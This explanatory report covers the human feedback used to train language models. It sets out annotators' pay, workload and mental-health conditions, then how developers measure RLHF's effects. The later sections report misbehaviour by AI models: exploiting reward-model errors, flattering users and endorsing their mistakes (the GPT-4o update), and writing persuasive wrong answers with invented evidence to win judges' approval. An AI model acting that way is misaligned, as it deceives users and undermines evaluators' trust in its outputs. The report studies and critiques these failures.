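Most Sama workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the people who checked their labels took home up to $2. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so workers took home between 11% and 16% of that. Sama replied that workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, but they work on their own computers.

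The companies and the workers also disagree about the pace. Three workers said managers expected 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed. Sama said the target was 70 passages, or nearly eight minutes each. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

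All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to keep working, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them decline work without penalty. The evidence on pay is strong, because Perrigo saw payslips and contracts. Four interviews are enough to show that some of the three dozen workers suffered, but not how many.

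Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories during a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Four workers remembered managers saying the reason was a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to other work and lost the bonus for explicit material, which had added about $70 a month to a basic salary of $170, and others lost their jobs.

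### What American data workers earn

The most detailed recent survey covers the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, ran it with TechEquity between April and July 2025. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and workers' networks. They received 160 replies and interviewed 15 respondents.

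People with grievances were probably more likely to answer TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, whose introduction said that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power". Its percentages may therefore make conditions look worse than they are for the workforce as a whole. The respondents also included search raters, content writers and moderators, and the report doesn't separate out those who compare model answers.

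Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned around $21. 23% had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

Many also worked unpaid hours. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. About a quarter received no pay for training, and 53% received none for the tests that qualify people for a project. For someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, three additional unpaid hours reduce the real rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their real rate, 73% thought it had at some point fallen below the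 minimum wage.

UCLA Anderson Review cites a much lower estimate, a median of $1.77 an hour, for Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found many of its early annotators. The estimate covers all sorts of small jobs across the platform and doesn't show what Anthropic paid.

Platforms often pay by the task. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents per task. At 10 cents per task, a worker would have to complete 20 tasks an hour to earn $2.

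### Professionals and sudden cancellations

Laboratories' demand for expert judgement has created much better-paid work. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more on Mercor and similar platforms, and *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) reports rates of $150 or more. Both articles also describe the work as insecure. At $100 an hour, a professional needs 226 hours to earn what the median respondent in the union's survey earned in a year, and a project may not last that long.

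Katya, who had lost work in content marketing to AI, liked her project at Mercor and thought the pay was good. Mercor paused it after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday, with an induction meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She rated chatbots' conversations for tone and how well the model had followed instructions, which is much closer to the annotation used in RLHF than the cancelled project was. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid that this job would disappear too.

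In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that more than 5,000 people had worked on at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Several contractors said they had recently heard that the project would run until the end of the year. Contractors also said that after it ended they received offers of similar work at lower pay. Mercor called the information Business Insider had obtained "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details were wrong.

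Individual annotators can also lose access. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for "violating community guidelines" before a friendly manager restored the account. The worker concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension.

### Disturbing material

RLHF can expose annotators to disturbing text even when their job is only to compare answers. To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer needs people to write such requests, as Anthropic's workers did, and somebody may have to read the model's replies. Workers who have sued Scale in the United States say they had to talk with a chatbot about how to commit suicide or poison a person. Scale told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health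 resources and an anonymous hotline.

In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. Opting out can also mean losing income. A worker at Telus, another data company, said that people who declined such material might find no other tasks available. Of the survey respondents, 62% said their employer provided no mental-health support, 22% had access to therapy by phone or video, and only 1% had a cap on the time they spent with sensitive content.

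Accounts of harm are consistent. TIME later profiled Richard Mathenge, one of the Sama workers, and again found that the months of reading had done harm. A Kenyan organiser told AFP that data workers suffered from anxiety and depression, which he blamed on long hours. He also said people who spent whole days labelling images of dead bodies had received no mental-health support. None of these sources compares annotators' mental health with that of similar people in other jobs, or measures it before and after a project, so the size of the effect is unknown.

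AI feedback can reduce annotators' exposure to harmful text. When Anthropic used a model to make its 183,000 harmlessness comparisons, no annotator had to read those pairs of answers. People may still have to write the provocative prompts and check a sample of the model's choices.

### Monitoring and legal action

Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software, and Moneywise reports that Mercor contractors have complained about intrusive surveillance. Customers have a legitimate interest in some checks, since they are paying for the judgement of a particular qualified person and not of a friend or a chatbot. The dispute is over how much information these checks require.

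noyb filed five complaints against Scale on October 27, 2026, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, under the EU's data protection law. As Bot Mutiny summarises them, up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers, and some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone with the resulting file could replay a whole work session as a video. Workers must also send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation. noyb wants regulators to fine Scale and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

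Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. On November 3, Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, noted that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. The contributors' agreement may not count as consent under EU law, because people must give consent freely and noyb says that workers must pass the identity check to earn money.

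The American cases are mostly about pay and employment status. An independent contractor in the United States has no right to the minimum wage, overtime or compensation for injuries at work, so a company can save a lot by treating annotators as contractors. AFP reported in October 2025 that workers had sued Scale over unpaid wages, contractor status and traumatic content. Scale declined to discuss the ongoing cases but said its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. Moneywise also reports open cases over whether such workers are really contractors. Kenya has no law regulating annotation work, and an association of 800 data labellers in Nairobi has drawn up a code of conduct for platforms.

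### Why people take the work

Many respondents to the union's survey wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home at times they chose, and 34% had a disability. One had caught COVID three times while working on a campus and moved to online work to avoid another infection. Another looked after a small daughter during the working day because childcare cost too much. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers on European platforms, many of them highly educated but with limited access to ordinary jobs, such as migrants and carers.

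The pay can also be better than the alternatives. When Sama announced the end of its work for OpenAI, workers objected that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish. But these are isolated examples. A proper comparison would compare hourly earnings, including unpaid time, with what the same people could earn nearby.

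Some conditions have improved. In 2023 Google's search raters, some of whom had earned $10 an hour, won an immediate rise to $14 and a promise of $15. In 2024 Accenture staff who work on Google's help pages negotiated a contract that requires 30 days' notice of layoffs and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. They aren't annotators, but their contract shows that a supplier to an AI company can accept such terms. Sama says it introduced new checks on sales after the dispute over images, and in January 2023 it announced that it would give up language work and content moderation. That protects its staff from disturbing text, although about 200 people were to lose their jobs when its contract with Facebook ended.

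### How conditions affect the data

Paying annotators by the task rewards speed. At $1.67 per comparison, an annotator who takes five minutes earns $20 an hour, and one who takes two minutes earns $50. Suppose hurrying reduces the chance of picking the better answer from 84% to 74%. Each label then supplies about 0.17 bits of information instead of 0.37, so the developer pays the same price for less than half as much information. Hurried annotators are also likely to rely on features they can see quickly, such as length and formatting.

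Annotators paid by the hour can still go unpaid for some of their work if the company limits the paid time for each task. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour or two and the worker got nothing. One such task required the worker to keep provoking a model until it misbehaved. Workers could lose two hours' pay if the model kept behaving well, which gives them a reason to submit responses that may not be real failures. More than half of the survey's respondents who had time targets said the targets were often too short for accurate work.

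Annotators under pressure may rely on AI for their feedback without the buyer's knowledge. Andrew Lauzon, who rates AI answers at GlobalLogic, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's own model, instead of spending an hour on research. Gemini's errors can then enter the data meant to correct them.

High turnover wastes what annotators have learned. Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% for more than three. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging factual accuracy and tone before the company moved her, without warning, to different tasks every day. At least several times a week, nearly half the respondents received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Poor communication does similar damage. A Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, but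 the document Perrigo saw contained no answer. By contrast, the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT could ask researchers such questions in a shared chat room.

Fear of suspension may also distort judgements. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. If a company penalises people for disagreeing with a reviewer, their safest strategy is to guess what the reviewer will say. One Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answers, and that managers wanted more work done rather than a proper appeal.

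These mechanisms are plausible, but the only evidence for them is workers' own accounts. The union's survey measured how many people thought they had too little time, but did not measure any effect on their error rate. UCLA Anderson Review raises the possibility that mistreatment harms the resulting systems, but provides no measurements of such harm.

A developer could cheaply test how payment by the task or by the hour affects accuracy. It would randomly assign annotators to one or the other and include items whose better answer is already known. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 80% takes about 1,450 judgements in each group, or roughly $5,000 of labelling in total at $1.67 each. Because one person's mistakes tend to be similar, the developer should spread the judgements over many annotators and collect some extra.

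### What a buyer can check

A buyer should ask what annotators earn per hour worked rather than the advertised rate. This is their total pay divided by all the time they spent, including waiting, training, qualifying tests and rejected work. For example, a platform that pays $5 for a 15-minute task can advertise $20 an hour. If it rejects one task in ten without pay, and each hour of tasks brings ten more minutes of unpaid waiting and reading, the annotator earns $15.43 an hour. The union's report also recommends telling workers the difference between their wage and the price the client pays, and the buyer can ask for this figure too.

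The vendor's assurances are not enough. OpenAI's understanding of the counselling at Sama, for example, was mistaken or disputed. A buyer can ask for anonymised payment and time records and speak to a random sample of annotators without their managers present. The contract can require the vendor to pay annotators for training and expired tasks, give notice before a project ends, and let suspended annotators appeal to a person. For disturbing material, the buyer can set a daily limit on exposure and pay for individual counselling during working hours, so that annotators don't lose pay or miss targets by attending.

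The right to decline such material does little for annotators if they lose work when they use it. A buyer can check for this by comparing annotators' paid hours in the month before they declined material and the month after.

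## Measuring whether conversation improved

Fair pay and careful checks make useful data more likely, but developers still have to test whether training on it improved the model. They usually run a blind comparison, in which people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which. In 2022 such tests showed large gains from RLHF. Researchers have since found several ways a model can win more comparisons without becoming more useful, so developers also have to measure length, flattery and correctness.

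### How to run a blind comparison

The most informative comparison is with the model as it stood just before RLHF, because RLHF is then the only difference between the two models. The software should show the answers in random order and remove anything that identifies a model, such as its name.

The test prompts must be new to both models. OpenAI split its data by customer, so no customer supplied both training and test prompts. One customer's prompts often resemble one another, so a random split would have put near-copies of training prompts into the test.

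At least some of the judges should be people who supplied no training data. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group for testing, and it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did, so the model had probably not just learned one team's tastes. Both groups judged responses to prompts that customers had written, so they sometimes had to guess what the customer wanted.

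The number of judgements determines how precise the win rate is. For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 55% on 500 comparisons has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 59%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons, which cost roughly $4,000 at the earlier price of $1.67 each.

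The formula gives too small a margin of error when several people judge the same prompt, because their judgements tend to agree. If five people judge each of 100 prompts, and judgements on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows to about 6.5 points. Picking the top scorer from many versions of a model creates another error. If a developer tests ten versions that are all as good as the old model, with 500 comparisons for each, the top scorer will win about 53% of its comparisons on average. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on fresh prompts.

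### InstructGPT's results

Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the same GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

Plain GPT-3 was a weak baseline, since nobody had trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI therefore also tested GPT-3 with introductory text containing examples, which made it more likely to answer. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text, and OpenAI used the one that the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT won against this version 71% of the time. The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

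These figures include the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, which is the best estimate of RLHF's own effect. The supervised step seems to have added about as much. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and those models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the supervised model. Annotators rated both above plain GPT-3, so the supervised model would probably have beaten plain GPT-3 at least 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds from the two steps multiply, giving $2.76 \times 2.33 = 6.4$ to 1. InstructGPT would then beat plain GPT-3 87% of the time, which is close to the 85% OpenAI measured.

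However, RLHF took more human work, since it needed rankings as well as demonstrations. The 73.4% doesn't show how well the supervised model would have done if OpenAI had spent the same money on more demonstrations.

Truthfulness improved too. On tasks where answers should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a supplied text, GPT-3 invented facts in 41% of its answers and the InstructGPT models in 21%. This comparison again covers both training steps. Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were less clear. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the improvements as small, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its size. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, offering several theories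 when a researcher asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

### Retraining on fresh feedback

Comparisons go out of date as the language model improves, so Anthropic retrained roughly every week. It used its best model to collect new comparisons, mixed them with the old ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and used that reward model to train a new language model.

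Annotators clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones, but the retrained models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so this didn't prove that fresh feedback was the reason. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter models, trained only to be helpful. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers by early models. The other learned from the same total number, with about 15,000 each from the early models, models whose answers a reward model had filtered, and the weekly retrained models. All other settings were the same, and annotators clearly preferred the second model. This is a good reason for a developer with a fixed budget to buy comparisons in several rounds.

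Answers become harder to judge with each round. Anthropic's final reward model predicted annotators' choices 74% of the time for the early models' answers, 70% for the filtered answers and 67% for the retrained models' answers. RLHF also makes a model's answers more alike, so annotators have less to choose between. Anthropic partly avoided this by collecting comparisons of answers from several versions of the model at once.

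### Effects on other abilities

Training a model to please annotators can make it worse at tasks they never judged, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". OpenAI's models trained this way fell behind GPT-3 in reading comprehension, translation and choosing sensible endings to short passages.

Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training reduced the drop in scores on every test, and the models outscored GPT-3 on a test of choosing endings. They still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. Annotators liked the answers about as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

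The effect of RLHF also depends on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues applied it to models of seven sizes and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and reading. The small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given only the question, and about as well as before when also given worked examples, except on a trivia test. A trial on a small model can therefore overstate how much RLHF would harm a large one. However, most of the answers that annotators compared came from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the data less suitable for the small ones.

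More recently, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy even in a small model. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, and the Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions and a broad multiple-choice exam neither fell nor rose. A developer therefore shouldn't expect RLHF to teach a model new facts.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

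Stiennon and colleagues had seen reward over-optimisation, in which annotators' approval falls as the reward model's scores keep rising. Measuring it precisely with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its judgements as the true standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained language models against the smaller reward models, and used the 6-billion-parameter model to score the results.

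The true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in the true score and KL is the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when KL is about 20, falls to 1.1 when KL is 80, and returns to zero when KL is about 148. The score the developer can see may still be rising throughout this decline.

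Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. At any distance from the starting point, the true score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

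They found no neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance that the developer allows. The mathematics is the same as for finding the tallest person in a crowd, where doubling the crowd raises the expected height of the tallest only slightly. If $K$ isn't the limit, going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the gain by about 3%, and going to 500,000 increases it by about 10%. The allowed distance should also grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Extra distance beyond that gives the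 model more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

This rule makes buying many comparisons look like poor value, but its derivation assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about which answers are good. Weekly retraining breaks that assumption, because each round collects comparisons of answers that the previous round improved. Anthropic's experiment with equal-sized datasets suggests that such comparisons are more useful.

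Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates fitted the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

Developers can look for over-optimisation without hiring more annotators. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the language model against only one of them. The two reward models' scores matched closely until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting that reward model's particular errors. This check can't catch an error that both reward models share, such as scoring long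 answers too highly, so people still need to compare versions saved at different points in training.

### Longer answers

Long answers can be more informative, but annotators and reward models may also reward length for its own sake. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length. They started from supervised versions of Llama-7B and used three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on a technical forum (Stack) and machine-made preferences about conversations (RLCD). They compared rewards before and after RLHF for answers of similar length, to find how much of the gain length didn't explain. They also ran RLHF with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

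| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of ordinary RLHF over the supervised model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points are well within the margin of error. The learned reward models did no better than a rule that ignored the answer's content.

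OpenAI's models were the judges, and they may have favoured long answers themselves, but this can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained by ordinary RLHF. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of only 48%. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged mere repetition, so the easiest way to write more was to add description.

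Some newer reward models have the opposite fault and penalise verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Four chose the right solution less often when it was the verbose one. One 8-billion-parameter model was correct 81% of the time when the right solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose. Removing the length signal from that model raised its accuracy on verbose right solutions to 76% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. The fifth model, DeBERTa, was the oldest type and strongly favoured longer solutions. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular reward model favours long or short answers before correcting it.

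AI judges also differ in how much they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs, each an answer and a longer version with no new facts. On a scale where 0 means no preference for the longer version, three judges scored between 0.24 and 0.44, while a Claude model scored −0.12. All five could tell a complete answer from one cut short, so a judge can pass that simple test and still reward padding.

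*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one correction, the length-controlled win rate. A statistical model predicts each judgement from the two models and the difference in length between their answers, and the researcher then calculates what the win rate would be with the length term removed. This brought automatic win rates closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models. But it can penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information, so it is best to report both the raw and length-controlled win rates.

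Penalising length during training is riskier. When Lamparth and colleagues deducted points for every token, the answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly, although its multiple-choice score didn't change. Neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed under the same training without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused the shift. Once longer answers no longer earned more reward, training apparently reinforced another quality that the reward model scored highly. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution. A developer who corrects one bias should measure length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the newly trained model, since testing the reward model on old answers won't reveal the change.

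### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how RLHF can increase it. If annotators tend to prefer agreement, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher, and reinforcement learning makes them more common.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correction. With a KL penalty weight of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or about 2.7, so the model ends up agreeing 40% of the time. A model that started at 1% would end up agreeing less than 3% of the time. Training therefore increases agreement with mistakes most on questions where the model is already unsure.

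To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a supervised model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A version of the model trained by RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised one.

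They suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but a developer could do so by having both the prompts' writers and other annotators judge the same pairs of answers. Anthropic's workers judged replies in their own conversations, whereas OpenAI's annotators mostly judged replies to customers.

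The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish an experiment that separates the causes, so the clicks are a likely but unproven contributor.

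OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic model. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the favourable results. A blind comparison can also miss sycophancy, because a person choosing between two replies may well pick the flattering one. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users prefer the new model. A simple test is to ask factual questions with and without a user's mistaken suggestion, and count how often the suggestion changes a correct answer.

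### Wrong answers that persuade people

Annotators can also prefer a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice. In one task, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, models wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers compared these judgments with the known correct results for 250 questions of each type.

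After RLHF, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers about stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for programs, but correctness hardly changed. When the model was wrong both before and after RLHF, people's acceptance of its answers about stories rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model made for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. Their acceptance of its programs rose from 30% to 48%. The RLHF-trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that the students wrote.

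Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original paper's experiment with stories. The software cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the language model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model wasn't given the story at all. Under those conditions a model can earn reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

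They then supplied the full stories to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of this gain depended on the full stories. They repeated only the version of the experiment with the general reward model and didn't repeat the tests with people, so they haven't shown whether the remaining errors became more persuasive.

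The programming experiment has less serious flaws. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code. The reward was also unusual, because a program earned it by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a rule Wen and colleagues chose to imitate the students' habits. It is fair to conclude that RLHF can produce persuasive errors when the reward can't detect mistakes, but the size of the effect in this study doesn't reliably predict its size in ordinary projects. To guard against such errors, a developer should include questions with known answers in every blind comparison and report how often the judges approved wrong answers.

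### What RLHF contributes to 2026 models

A 2026 model's win rate over its predecessor is weak evidence of what RLHF achieved, because the base model, the examples and the automatically checked training have usually changed too. The reinforcement learning may itself combine several rewards. OpenAI says it rewarded GPT-4o for correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and following the company's published rules of behaviour. Gains in mathematics and programming probably come more from training with programs that check the results. Human preferences have a more obvious role in tone, clarity and advice, where no program can pick the better answer, but it is unknown how much of a current model's quality in these areas comes from RLHF.

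When RLHF is a separate stage, a developer can measure its contribution by comparing the model saved just before it with the one saved just after. InstructGPT's 73.4% and the win rates that Singhal and colleagues measured both came from such comparisons. In both cases, RLHF started from models that had learned only from text and example answers. A 2026 model has often had much more training before RLHF, so it may gain less. The stage can also do harm, as NVIDIA found when RLHF weakened its model's ability to follow instructions.

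When the developer mixes human preferences with other rewards, no such before-and-after pair exists. The developer has to train two copies from the same starting point, with the same prompts and amount of computing, and leave the human-preference reward out of one. If the reward model learned partly from AI feedback, this comparison measures the value of the reward model, not of the human feedback alone. To isolate the value of the human feedback, the developer has to train another pair using reward models that learn from the same comparisons, one with labels from people and the other with labels from a model, as in Google's experiment on summaries.

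## Measuring whether harmful outputs fell

A model that wins more blind comparisons isn't necessarily safer, because people may prefer the answer that helps with something dangerous. Developers therefore test for harm separately. When they report that harm has fallen, they may mean that the model writes less toxic text (insults, threats and slurs), writes less biased text (text that treats groups of people differently), or complies with harmful requests less often. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For example, polite instructions for poisoning somebody contain no toxic or biased language.

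### How researchers test for each kind of harm

| | Toxic text | Biased text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The opening of a passage, often an offensive one | Paired sentences about different groups, or questions about people | A request for forbidden help, alone or within a conversation |
| What researchers measure | How offensive the continuation is | Whether the model treats the groups differently | Whether the answer gives the help |
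| Who or what grades it | A toxicity classifier, annotators or both | Usually a formula | Annotators or an AI judge, applying a written policy |
| What can mislead them | Very short or incoherent text scores well | A model that is more certain about everything can look more biased | A model that refuses everything scores perfectly |

To test InstructGPT for toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings for models to continue. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, rated the continuations. For 1,729 openings, annotators also rated how toxic each continuation was, how toxic it was compared with what the opening led them to expect, and how well it followed from the opening. The researchers used a larger share of highly toxic openings than the standard test does. This raised every model's toxicity, so the results are useful for comparing these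 models but not for estimating how often users would see toxic text.

For bias, they used two collections of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. A pair might differ only in whether a technician is "he" or "she". The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. If $p$ is the first sentence's share of their combined probability, the score is the entropy

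$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model that assigns equal probability to the stereotype and its opposite has $p = 0.5$ and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model with $p = 0.8$ scores 0.72 bits, which counts as more biased. But $p = 0.2$ also gives 0.72 bits, so the score doesn't show whether the model assigns more probability to the stereotype or to its opposite.

Ordinary prompts are a poor test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. OpenAI's annotators recorded whether answers to customers' prompts contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group, but such answers were too rare to show significant differences between models. If 0.5% of a model's answers had one of these faults and training halved that share, a developer would need about 9,400 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers therefore write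 requests that a model should refuse, or pay people to try to provoke harmful answers.

### Why InstructGPT was less toxic only on request

When the prompt told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, according to both Perspective API and the annotators. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

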